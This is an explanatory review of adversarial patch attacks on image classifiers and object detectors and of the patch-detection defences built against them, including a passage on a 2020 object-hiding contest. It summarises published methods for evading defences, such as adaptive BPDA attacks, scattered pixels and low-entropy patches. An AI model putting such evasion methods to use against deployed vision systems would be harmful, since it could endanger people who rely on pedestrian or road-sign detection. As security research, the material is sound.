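# Sparse adversarial patches and the detectors built to find them

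## Adversarial patches, patch detectors and what "sparse" means

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker has altered to make a computer vision model err. The attacker can change the pixels there as much as they like, and can print the patch and stick it on a real object. Research on these patches began in 2017 with programs that label photographs, and has since moved on to programs that find people and road signs. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) deals with patches against vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

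Defenders have built programs that look for the patch and cover or erase it. Attackers have responded by changing fewer pixels, scattering the changed pixels, or making the changes hard to see. Researchers call all of these "sparse" or "stealthy", although a defence that fails against one may well work against another.

### From adversarial examples to patches

Adversarial patches grew out of an older discovery, the adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person does not. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines it using two classifiers, the model and a human annotator. The model changes its answer between the original and the altered image, the human does not, and the perceived distance between the two images stays below a set threshold. The standard example, which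 reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint, is a photograph of a panda that a model labels "gibbon" after a change people don't notice.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a model computes its score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, and no value may move by more than ε. The attacker raises the score most by moving every value by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so even with ε at 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the score rises by about 1,050 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued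 that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same attack to work. With a much larger ε of 0.25, a one-step attack based on this idea made one network misread 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits.

An attack of this kind needs control of every pixel in the image, which someone standing in front of a camera does not have. A patch changes few pixels, but there is no limit on how much each may change.

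*Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced the idea of replacing part of an image outright, without trying to hide the change. Brown, Mané and colleagues trained the replacement to work in scenes they had never photographed. At each training step, they pasted the patch into a random photograph at a random place, size and angle, computed the probability the model gave to a chosen label, and adjusted the patch's pixels to raise it. Training therefore maximises an average over photographs, positions and transformations, so the patch cannot depend on any one background. In their demonstration, VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled a tabletop scene "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

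Brown and colleagues trained one version of the patch against five models together (an ensemble attack). They trained another against four models and tested it on a fifth that was left out of training. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, did much worse, so the patch's effect didn't come only from looking like a toaster. But the patches had to be large. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) put the size needed at about 10% of the image for an attack that worked in about 90% of conditions, and about 35% for a similar result with a disguised patch.

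Such a sticker is plainly visible, so the patched image does not meet the closeness condition in the definition of an adversarial example. Brown and colleagues thought this mattered little because many models run with nobody checking each input, and a person who does notice the sticker may take it for art.

Karmon and colleagues made a smaller patch, a square of 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, or about 2% of it, and kept it off the main object. They also wrote the operation as a formula that later papers have taken over:

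x′ = (1 − m) * x + m * d

Here x is the original image, d holds the new pixel values, and x′ is the patched image. The mask m is one at every pixel of the patch and zero everywhere else, and the star means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patched image therefore takes its pixels from d where m is one and keeps the original pixels elsewhere. The patch budget is the share of ones in m.

The formula puts no bound on the gap between d and x, but d must be a colour that an image can hold. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* that one early attack, DPatch, broke this rule and so produced no actual image. Following the rule makes an attack less effective. When Karmon and colleagues let d take any value, their reusable patches made the target label the model's top choice on 89% of test images, against 74.1% when they kept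 d within the valid range. The formula also doesn't require the ones in m to form a single block. Early attackers used squares and circles because those are easy to print and paste.

### Image classifiers, object detectors and patch detectors

An image classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. Two object detectors recur in this literature. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, while YOLO predicts boxes and labels in a single pass.

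A patch that fools a classifier may not fool an object detector. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the toaster patch into an image of ordinary objects, and Faster R-CNN still recognised them all. They attributed this to the number of targets, since Faster R-CNN classifies roughly 20,000 regions per image. Their own patch attacked the boxes and the labels together. A 20-by-20-pixel square in the top left corner cut the model's mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects correctly, from 75.10% to 0.98% without covering any of the objects it suppressed.

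A patch detector is a defence, usually a separate program that runs before the attacked model and decides whether an image contains an adversarial patch or where the patch lies. If it finds one, the defence can cover the patch with an occlusion mask or replace it with a plausible background. *IPG* (2025) lists this approach alongside robust training, which teaches the model itself to withstand patches, and certified defences, which come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the prediction.

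An attack fools an object detector when the detector misses an object, such as a pedestrian, and fools a patch detector when the detector misses the patch itself. Success against one is no evidence of success against the other, yet many attack papers test only against object detectors. Testing against patch detectors is also hampered by a lack of patch datasets for benchmarking, which, according to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), still holds back the development of defences.

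### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

A white-box attacker knows the attacked model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker has to work from the model's outputs or from other models. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can send images to a classifier and read the scores it returns. The method tries a random alteration, keeps it if the score moves in the desired direction, and repeats. Other black-box attackers train the patch on a model of their own and hope it also works on the target model.

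In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get round it. But an attacker can know every parameter of the classifier and nothing about the patch detector in front of it. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a scattered-patch attack, assumes this. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), an attack with patches that are hard to see, likewise made its patches against the undefended model before testing them on six defences. If a patch gets past a defence in such a test, the result is stronger because the patch was not designed to evade that defence. A defence that stops the patch still has not been tested against an adaptive attack.

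Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most of the existing defences that clean up an image before classification. One such defence smooths away abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. As He and colleagues explain, an attacker can defeat it by including the smoothing in the patch's training, so that the patch still works after smoothing.

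The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of images on which it achieves its goal, counting only those the model originally classified correctly. This rate depends heavily on the goal, since a targeted attack must produce one chosen label while an untargeted attack needs only a wrong one. With valid pixel values, the reusable patches of Karmon and colleagues made the target label the top label in 74.1% of attempts, and did so with at least 90% confidence in 28.3%. The same patches replaced the original label with some other label in 78.9% of attempts.

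Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 clean images and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify half of those 80. The attack success rate is 50%, measured over the 80 images, and the robust accuracy is 40%, measured over all 100. For targeted attacks, robust accuracy can't be calculated from the success rate in this way, because a banana image that the model doesn't classify as the target, a toaster, may still be misclassified as something else. When a defence is in place, both scores should be based on the model's output with the defence applied.

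### Gradients and saliency maps

Most white-box attacks and many patch detectors rely on gradients. The loss measures how far the model's output is from what the attacker wants, and the gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient's sign shows whether to brighten or darken the pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the fast gradient sign method uses only this sign. An attacker computes the gradient, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. The gradient's size estimates how important each pixel is, so an attacker with a small patch budget can use it to choose which pixels to change.

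A saliency map is brightest where the model's output is most sensitive to changes in the input image. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses a late layer of the network to produce a coarser map of the regions that support a given label. A compact patch often shows up in a saliency map as a dense bright cluster, and many patch detectors look for such clusters.

This trace is not always dependable. Brown and colleagues believed that their patch worked because it was far more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by taking patched images, following the gradient until the model returned to the original label, and recording which pixels had to change. Much of the change fell outside the patch, and in some images hardly any of it fell inside. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, but it is enough to show that a patch can control the output without standing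 out in the gradients.

Despite the similar name, image gradients are differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and computing them requires no model. Noisy patches tend to have large image gradients, so smoothing looked like a promising defence.

### Few pixels, scattered pixels and invisible changes

In the patch formula, an attacker chooses how many ones to put in m, where to put them, and how much d may differ from x at those positions. A pixel-sparse attack changes very few pixels. It is usually measured by the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes. A distributed patch has pixels in several separate places. A low-visibility patch makes changes that people hardly notice, however many pixels it covers. Croce and colleagues use "sparse" for scattered pixels, square patches and thin frames around the edge of an image, and they say that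 the changes are visible.

An attack can have any one of these properties alone:

- **Pixel-sparse only:** Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, could push 68.36% of the small test images in the CIFAR-10 collection into at least one wrong class by changing a single pixel, which lies in one place and can be plain to see.
- **Distributed only:** large, bright stickers all over a stop sign form a distributed patch, though they cover many pixels and no driver would miss them.
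- **Low-visibility only:** the patch of Dutta and Zhang is one solid square over 14% of the image, and people comparing it with the clean original picked it out only 4.2% of the time.

Changing more pixels can make an attack less visible. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a five-pixel attack that can be less noticeable than a one-pixel attack, because the search also penalises large changes. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that sparse changes are often clearly visible, and limits how much each pixel may change.

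None of the three properties guarantees that a patch will evade a patch detector. When He and colleagues tried an older attack that spreads several stickers over an object, it failed against PatchCleanser, a certified defence, because covering part of the pattern spoiled the rest. How easily people notice a patch is not a reliable guide either. Dutta and Zhang also tested a comparison patch, MPGD, whose pixel values could move by at most 16 steps out of 255. People spotted it 94.5% of the time, yet its success rate was still 95.7% against one defence, DIFFender, though only 11.6% against another, SAC. A low pixel count is even weaker evidence, since an attacker can achieve it without testing the patch on either a patch detector or a human viewer. In *RPAttack*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) hid every object in a standard test set from two object detectors by changing 0.32% of the pixels.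 Their scoring rule rewards a small area and missing detection boxes, but has no term for what a viewer or a patch detector would notice.

RPAttack, DorPatch and IAP each come close to isolating one of the three properties, but only IAP does so cleanly. RPAttack changes few pixels, and those pixels also lie in many separate regions. DorPatch is scattered, but He et al. also made it hard to see and trained it to keep working when partly covered, so its successes cannot all be attributed to scattering.

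## What patch detectors look for in an image

A patch detector relies on a cue, a measurable property that patches have and the rest of an image mostly lacks. Some defences use a hand-written rule, such as a limit on how sharply pixels may change within a small area. Others train a network to learn the cue from examples of patches. The designers mostly had compact, high-contrast patches in mind, and anyone who knows the cue can predict which other patches would get through.

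### Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built a defence of the same name (LGS) on the large image gradients that noisy patches tend to have. It measures the gradient at each pixel in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b, and combines the two into one number:

‖∇x(a, b)‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

The defence then rescales these numbers so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The result is a map, g, of how sharp the image is at each point. It divides the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and averages g over each block. Where the average is 0.1 or less, it sets g to zero, which leaves the block unchanged. In the remaining blocks, it multiplies every pixel by 1 − λg, with λg capped at 1.

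The factor λ sets the strength of the defence. At 2.3, the highest value Naseer and colleagues reported, any pixel in a flagged block with g above about 0.43 drops to zero. The name "smoothing" is slightly misleading, since the defence fades sharp pixels out rather than blending them with their neighbours. It acts only on flagged blocks because applying the formula to the whole picture would remove useful detail from clean images.

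Naseer and colleagues tested LGS with the Inception v3 classifier on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. LGS raised accuracy from 11.00% to 70.90% against the 42-by-42-pixel patches of Karmon and colleagues, and from 0.78% to 69.37% against 60-by-60 patches, which cover about 4% of the image. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.61% to 71.05%. Lowering λ to 1.5 raised clean accuracy to 72.72% but reduced accuracy against the larger patches to 55.67%.

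This cue would not reveal a patch whose colours vary gently, however large. The rescaling would also make a faint patch harder to detect, because g compares each pixel with the sharpest edge anywhere in the image. If the photograph contains a black railing against a white sky, moderate noise elsewhere gets a low score.

### Dense clusters in the saliency map

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, compared a patch to a watermark on a photograph and tried to remove it, so his defence became known as digital watermarking. It looks for a dense cluster of influential pixels in the classifier's saliency map. A compact patch tends to produce such a cluster, while the influential pixels in a clean photograph are more spread out.

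The defence first computes a saliency map for the label the classifier gave. It marks the pixels whose saliency exceeds a threshold, then cleans up the marked regions with erosion and dilation, which shrink and grow them. It discards any connected region whose area falls below a second threshold. The regions that remain become the occlusion mask, and the classifier labels the image again with those regions blacked out.

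Hayes tested this defence on 400 ImageNet photographs with the classifier VGG-19. It neutralised 98.0% of successful targeted patches that covered 2% of the image, 67.2% of those that covered 10%, and only 15.3% of those that covered 25%. Some of that decline is unavoidable because a large patch hides part of the picture. Even a version that was given the patch's exact location and filled the hole from its surroundings recovered only 68.5% of images at the 25% size.

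Weak attacks were harder to stop than strong ones. Against untargeted patches of the 2% size, the defence succeeded in 63.0% of cases. Hayes's explanation is that such an attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the patch has just enough influence to change it and leaves a fainter cluster in the saliency map. Detectors that rely on this cue can therefore miss patches that barely work.

The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, because every photograph has some salient region, and without a patch that region is usually the object. VGG-19's accuracy on clean images fell from 74.2% to 65.4%. On the full ImageNet validation set with Inception v3, Naseer and colleagues measured a much larger fall, from 75.61% to 52.77%. On the small CIFAR-10 images, Chiang and colleagues found that the defended model was more accurate with a five-by-five-pixel patch (59.3%) than without one (45.3%),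 because the patch drew the occlusion mask away from the object.

### The same number of pixels, packed or scattered

Both defences depend on suspicious pixels lying close together. For example, a patch budget of 3% on an image of 224 by 224 pixels allows about 1,505 changed pixels. Packed into a square, they almost fill a window of 39 by 39, which holds 1,521. Spread evenly over the image, they lie nearly six pixels apart, and the same window contains only about 46 of them, or 3% of its pixels. A rule that flags any window in which at least half the pixels look suspicious would catch the square but miss the scattered pixels.

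The margin is narrower for LGS. One of its 15-by-15 blocks would contain about seven scattered changes. If the defence compares every pixel with the next one to the right and the next one below, each isolated change raises g at three pixels. Even if g reached its maximum of 1 at all of them, the block's average would be about 0.09, just under the threshold of 0.1, and ordinary texture in the photograph could easily push it over.

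Hayes tested his own defence by keeping the number of changed pixels at 2% of the image and spreading them over larger and larger regions. He chose their positions at random and broke up any clusters. The attacker knew how the defence worked but had to estimate its thresholds.

| Region in which the changed pixels could lie | Attack success on VGG-19 | Successful attacks that the defence neutralised |
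|---|---|---|
| 2% of the image | 71.1% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 70.8% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 74.1% | 29.9% |
| 100% | 80.5% | 4.6% |

This is good evidence that scattering alone can defeat a density cue, because the pixel count stayed fixed and Hayes did nothing to hide the changes from a viewer, though the evidence comes from one classifier and 400 photographs. Scattering didn't weaken the attack either, which succeeded somewhat more often as the region grew. A sticker cannot easily scatter pixels this way, but Hayes points out that someone who uploads an image to an online classification service controls every pixel.

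### Breaking both defences with solid squares

Chiang and colleagues broke these two defences without scattering, using an adaptive attack that placed ordinary square patches in the corners of the image.

Both defences contain hard thresholds, which are an obstacle for an adaptive attacker. A threshold's output stays flat and then jumps, so the attacker has no useful gradient to follow. With backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence to compute the model's output, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient. The simplest stand-in returns the image unchanged.

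Naseer and colleagues had foreseen this attack and tested it on 1,000 images. BPDA succeeded 18% of the time against LGS, compared with 88% against the undefended classifier. They argued that LGS reduces the noise in a patch almost to zero, leaving little for the attack to exploit.

Chiang and colleagues used BPDA against Hayes's defence. Against LGS, training the patch through the smoothing formula was enough, even though the block and threshold steps have no usable gradient. For patches of 42, 52 and 60 pixels a side, robust accuracy with LGS fell from 78%, 75% and 71% when the attack ignored the defence to 14%, 5% and 3% when the attack took it into account. With Hayes's defence, it fell from 56%, 49% and 45% to 13%, 8% and 5%. They used the same classifiers as the original papers and first roughly reproduced the original results, so the difference comes from the attack.

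LGS also performs poorly against plain BPDA. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) tested it with the object detector Faster R-CNN on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Under attack by 100-by-100-pixel patches, mean average precision with LGS was 35.2% when the attack was not adapted to the defence and 15.9% when it used BPDA. With no defence, it was 14.4%. The low success rate that Naseer and colleagues reported seems to be specific to the attack they ran, yet in 2025 Chattopadhyay and colleagues described LGS as the most resistant to BPDA of the defences against localised attacks.

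Later attacks that get past LGS or Hayes's defence with a scattered or faint patch may be more convenient for the attacker, but these results show that a solid square could have worked too.

### SAC: a network trained to outline patches

Liu and colleagues proposed Segment and Complete (SAC), a defence that learns what patches look like instead of following a fixed rule about sharpness or saliency. It uses a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. For each of two image collections, they trained the U-Net on 55,000 pictures, each with one 100-by-100-pixel square patch that could take any colours. The U-Net outputs the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and SAC flags pixels with a probability above 0.5.

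Attackers can also design patches to fool the network that finds them. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second round of training, in which they repeatedly made new patches designed to fool the U-Net and trained it to outline them. This round doesn't involve the object detector, so one trained U-Net can protect different object detectors.

The U-Net may still miss part of a patch, and the second half of SAC fills in the gaps by assuming that the patch is a square. It considers every position for squares of several fixed sizes, up to 125 pixels a side on COCO. For each candidate it counts the pixels on which the square and the U-Net's mask disagree. If the square's side is s, the U-Net has flagged N pixels in the whole image, and n of those lie inside the square, the count is

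d = s² + N − 2n

SAC covers the whole square if d/s² is at most a tolerance γ. It starts with γ at 0.1 and raises it in steps until some square qualifies or γ reaches about 0.99. For a given γ and a square patch of one of the allowed sizes, the completed mask is guaranteed to cover the entire patch if the U-Net's errors amount to at most a fraction γ of the patch's area. SAC then blacks out the covered area and passes the image to the object detector.

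On COCO, SAC left mean average precision on clean images at 49.0%. Under attack by 100-by-100 patches, it raised the score from 14.4% to 45.0%, or to 44.0% when the attack was adaptive. Most of the resistance to adaptive attacks came from the second round of training, which raised the U-Net's score from 18.7% to 40.5%. Shape completion added the remaining 3.5 points. Completion helped more on xView, a collection of overhead images, where it raised the score under patches of the same size from 15.4% to 22.1%.

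Since γ is always below 1, a square can qualify only if n is more than half of N, the total number of flagged pixels in the image. Suppose an attacker uses a distributed patch made of two equal squares far apart, and the U-Net outlines both perfectly. Then N is 2s² and n is s² for each square, so d is s² and neither qualifies. The 1,505 scattered pixels in the earlier example also fail to qualify, because even the largest allowed square would cover only 31% of a 224-by-224 image and so contain about 31% of them.

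Such an attack might fail. When the shape of the patch is unknown, SAC covers the pixels that the U-Net flagged as well as any completed squares. This setting worked well against circles, rectangles, triangles and other solid shapes of equal area. The U-Net's design doesn't require flagged pixels to be close together, but the patches in its training images were all solid squares, and Liu and colleagues tested one patch per image.

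Liu and colleagues tested fainter patches by limiting how far each pixel could move from its original value. SAC's score dropped as the limit tightened but stayed well above the undefended model's. They suggest training on faint patches to reduce this weakness. Dutta and Zhang later probed it with IAP.

SAC can also fail in two ways after it has found the patch. On COCO, the object detector sometimes mislabels the black square covering the patch as a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. If the patch lies over an object, covering the patch hides the object too.

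*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at almost the same time, takes a similar approach without the assumption about shape. It trains a different segmentation network, also with a threshold of 0.5, then widens the resulting mask by a few pixels and fills it with the average colour of the dataset. Against patches covering 2% of each ImageNet photograph, accuracy was 14.35% without a defence and 75.60% with PatchZero. An adaptive attack reduced PatchZero's accuracy to 55.46%, a drop of about 20 points, compared with the one point SAC lost on COCO. The two tests differ in task and data, but Xu and colleagues also believe that their way of approximating the threshold makes their adaptive attack stronger than the one Liu and colleagues used. If so, SAC's small loss may partly reflect a weaker attack.

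### Jedi: high local entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, returned to a cue that needs no knowledge of the attacked model. Entropy measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a window are. If p_k is the share of pixels in the window that have the value k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

The entropy of an image window ranges from 0, when the window is one flat colour, to 8 bits, when all 256 brightness levels are equally common. Tarchoun and colleagues compared 50-by-50-pixel pieces of patches with pieces of natural photographs and found that the patches' average entropy was at least about 30% higher. They also tracked the entropy of a patch while training it by the method of Brown and colleagues. The patch began as a flat colour, but its entropy quickly passed the average for natural images and ended up close to that of random noise.

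The defence slides a window over the image and computes the entropy at each position. It keeps the positions above a threshold that depends on the image:

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in a set of clean images. The weight w₁ reflects how many false alarms the user will tolerate, and w₂ adjusts for the entropy of the image being checked, since a fixed threshold would not suit both a clear sky and a forest.

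The threshold usually leaves an incomplete outline of the patch along with some natural detail. Natural high-entropy areas tend to be edges, which leave scattered traces, so Jedi deletes scattered clusters. An autoencoder, here a small network that learns to rebuild complete shapes from fragments, turns the remainder into a full mask. It was trained on masks showing likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches. Jedi then fills the masked area from the edge inwards, using a weighted mix of nearby pixels. The version of Jedi described in *SpaNN* (2025) can also raise an alarm by checking whether the model's output changes after the filling.

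Jedi raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs from 39.26% to 64.34%, against 74.10% on clean ones. With object detectors, it worked much better on indoor images than on outdoor images full of natural detail. Indoors, it raised average precision under attack from 39.60% to 88.21%, against 91.47% on clean images. Outdoors, the score rose from 12.17% to 28.03%, against 53.22% on clean images. Tarchoun and colleagues also tested patches that a generative network had made to look like real objects. Outdoors, Jedi's mask matched the location of such a patch well in 38.80% of cases, compared with 73.11% for LGS. A patch can therefore escape detection by this cue when the background is busy.

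The obvious adaptive attack on Jedi is a patch with low entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues built one by periodically pausing training and replacing colours in the patch with similar ones until its entropy fell below a set limit. These patches partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate against the undefended classifier fell from 64% to 8%. They conclude that a patch may need high entropy because it has to fit a lot of information into a small area, but note that this is an experimental observation that still needs a theoretical proof. A better search for low-entropy patches might weaken the attack less.

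Their argument also depends on the area being small. In a 39-by-39 window with a natural entropy of 5 bits, changing 46 scattered pixels, as in the earlier example, to 46 different values that did not occur there before adds only about 0.2 bits, whereas a compact patch resembling random noise would bring the window close to 8. If an attacker used several small pieces instead, each might exceed the threshold, but Jedi's filter for protecting natural edges could then delete them as scattered clusters, which might let a distributed patch evade detection. A low-visibility patch that stays close to the colours already in the image might also keep the entropy near its natural level. Neither possibility was tested in the low-entropy attack.

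### Unfamiliar patches and natural noise

SAC and PatchZero learn from examples, so their success depends partly on how much a new patch resembles the ones they were trained on. Kumar and Agarwal measured this dependence in *The Unseen Adversaries*. They pasted each of ten patches from an existing benchmark onto 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, which gave 40,000 patched images, and left another 4,000 photographs clean.

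Their patch detector decides only whether an image contains a patch. It does not locate the patch, so another program would have to cover the patch or repair the image. An image network, either the convolutional VGG16 or a vision transformer, converts the image into a list of numerical features, and a simple classifier learns to separate clean images from patched ones. Each training run used clean images and only one of the ten patches.

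When the test images carried the same patch as the training images, an AdaBoost classifier using VGG16 features was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. With the other nine patches, AdaBoost was among the classifiers that lost the most accuracy. The best combination on those patches was the vision transformer with a linear classifier, which averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect scores on familiar patches can give a false sense of security.

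Performance also depended on the training patch. On COCO, the best combination averaged between 73% and 86% on unfamiliar patches, depending on which one it had trained on. All ten patches came from the same source, which optimised them against the same three classifiers. The averages therefore show how well the method transfers between patches of this kind, and a scattered or low-visibility patch could be considerably harder to detect.

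Kumar and Agarwal added three kinds of natural noise to the test images only. On familiar patches, accuracy with VGG16 and the linear classifier fell from 97.8% to 95.9% on COCO and from 97.9% to 94.9% on ImageNet. On unfamiliar patches, the best combination lost another five to six percentage points. Adding random noise to the training images did not help, and standard ways of varying the training images, such as cutting out pieces or shifting the colours, made little consistent difference.

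One of the three kinds, impulse noise, sets scattered single pixels to extreme values. A pixel-sparse, distributed attack does roughly the same, so a patch detector that learns to ignore impulse noise could also ignore such an attack.

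## The 2020 contest to hide objects with few pixels

The 2020 Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection scored attacks on object detectors partly by how many pixels they changed. Alibaba and Tsinghua University organised the contest, and 1,701 teams entered. *Proceedings of the CIKM AnalytiCup 2020* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2021) lists it as one of two challenges held alongside CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. The teams that reported finishing first, second, fourth, seventh and seventeenth published their methods, which differ mainly in the shape of the patch and how they choose its position.

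### Rules and scoring

Each team received about 1,000 COCO photographs, resized to 500 by 500 pixels, and had to alter them so that object detectors no longer found anything. Teams could change at most 2% of each image, or 5,000 pixels. The changed pixels could form at most ten connected regions, where pixels count as connected if they touch at a side or a corner. Changed pixels could take any colour.

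The organisers scored every image on four object detectors. Teams had full access to two of them, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, and knew nothing about the other two. In their announcement, reproduced in *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020), the organisers billed the contest as the first in the world to combine white-box and black-box attacks on several object detectors.

The winners, Liu, Zhu and Huang (2020), in *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*, give the score for one image on one object detector as

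S = (1 − min(F(x), F(x′)) / F(x)) × (2 − R / 5000)

Here F(x) is the number of boxes the object detector draws on the original image, F(x′) is the number it draws on the altered one, and R is the number of changed pixels. The first factor is the share of boxes removed, and the minimum stops it from going below zero if the attack adds boxes. The second factor falls from 2, when almost no pixels change, to 1 at the limit of 5,000.

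Suppose an object detector draws ten boxes on a photograph, and an attack that changes 1,000 pixels removes eight of them. The score is 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. Removing a ninth box would raise the score only if it took fewer than 1,000 more pixels, since 0.9 × 1.6 is also 1.44. With 1,000 images and four detectors, the total could approach 8,000 but not reach it, because an attack has to change some pixels.

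The formula only counts boxes, so an attack that hid all three people in a photograph but produced three false boxes would score zero. Huang and colleagues later used the same images and essentially the same formula to compare RPAttack with two of the contest entries.

### The winning method: restarts and lines

Liu, Zhu and Huang scored 3,761. Their method chooses a small number of important pixels by the size of the gradient. They found that choosing all the pixels at the start works badly, because the pixels cluster on objects that respond to the attack at once, while other objects barely respond until later.

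The solution is to choose the pixels again several times. The method runs the image through YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, computes the gradient, picks the k pixels where it is largest, and changes them in the direction that helps the attack. It then repeats the process from the altered image, hence the name "warm restart". By then, the objects that responded early contribute less, and the gradient is largest at pixels that matter for the rest. The method stops after a set number of restarts, such as ten, or when the score no longer improves, and keeps the best image.

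The loss also gives the most weight to the boxes that are hardest to remove. It divides boxes into four bands by the model's confidence in them, and each band has ten times the weight of the one below.

The chosen pixels may form more than ten separate regions, which would break the region rule. The method therefore picks one pixel at random, draws a line of changed pixels to its nearest neighbour, sets the first pixel aside and repeats. A line joins two distant pixels with the fewest changes, and the pixels along it can also contribute to the attack.

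A final step adjusts k and the maximum line length for each image. If the image already scores above 3.3 out of 4 on the two known models, the method uses only ten key pixels and leaves out any line that would need more than 100 changed pixels. If it scores below 3, the method uses 35 key pixels and allows lines of up to 500. Liu, Zhu and Huang intended this step to improve results on the hidden models.

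| Models attacked | Restarts and lines | Adjustment for each image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 only | yes | no | over 2,500 |
| Faster R-CNN only | yes | no | over 2,600 |
| Both | yes | no | over 3,560 |
| Both | yes | yes | over 3,761 |

Attacking both models together produced the largest gain, about 900 points or more. The final adjustment added about 200, though some of that may have come from using fewer pixels on the known models rather than hiding more objects from the unknown ones. Every version in the comparison used both restarts and lines, so we can't tell from the winners' results how much either contributed.

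### Grids, stars and crosses

Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) took second place with *DPAttack*, which uses shapes drawn in advance. They placed a grid of lines, or a star-like shape that they call an asteroid, at the centre of each box the object detector had found. They then optimised only the colours. Their loss ignores any candidate box whose score has dropped below the detection threshold, so each step works on the objects the detector still finds and on any false boxes the attack has created.

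The shapes were compared on each model separately. "Success" means no box remained in the image. The maximum score on one model is 2,000.

| Shape | YOLOv4: pixels changed | YOLOv4: success | YOLOv4: score | Faster R-CNN: pixels changed | Faster R-CNN: success | Faster R-CNN: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, 80% of box size | 0.89% | 96.2% | 1,515 | 1.05% | 65.4% | 1,241 |
| Star, full box size | 1.14% | 100% | 1,401 | 1.27% | 78.8% | 1,203 |
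| Grid, 1 line each way | 0.45% | 75% | 1,423 | 0.55% | 15.3% | 906 |
| Grid, 2 lines each way | 0.87% | 100% | 1,457 | 1.10% | 61.5% | 1,160 |
| Grid, 3 lines each way | 1.29% | 100% | 1,305 | 1.47% | 86.5% | 1,076 |
| Grid, 4 lines each way | 1.54% | 100% | 1,158 | 1.63% | 84.6% | 1,017 |

On Faster R-CNN, the three-line grid hid every object in 86.5% of images and the smaller star did so in only 65.4%, but the star scored higher because the formula rewarded using fewer pixels. Choosing the best-scoring shape for each image raised the totals to 1,563 on YOLOv4 and 1,436 on Faster R-CNN.

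Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to how far a local change spreads. YOLOv4 shrinks the image by a factor of 32 before making its predictions, so each of its features draws on a large part of the image. Faster R-CNN's features draw on smaller areas, and the model pools all the features in a region before classifying it, which dilutes a change to a few of them.

The attack in *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (Bao, 2020) came fourth. It used a cross, much like Wu and colleagues' grid with one line each way. Bao put the crossing point at the centre of the object's box. During training, an object detector learns to link an object with boxes centred close to it. When the detector later deletes overlapping boxes for the same object, it is more likely to delete those far from the centre. Bao concluded that the centre was vulnerable, but did not test the cross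 elsewhere.

The long arms also help because they reach from one side of the object to the other, while a square of the same area affects only one part of it. Bao varied the thickness of the arms according to the number of objects in the image and believed that thinner arms were more effective because they reached more of the model's features.

Against YOLOv4, Bao's attack lowers the highest confidence in the image until no boxes remain. The same approach rarely worked on Faster R-CNN, which considers more than ten times as many candidate regions. When it failed, Bao switched to lowering the average confidence over all regions, aiming to hide as many objects as possible instead of all of them.

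### Letting the model choose the location

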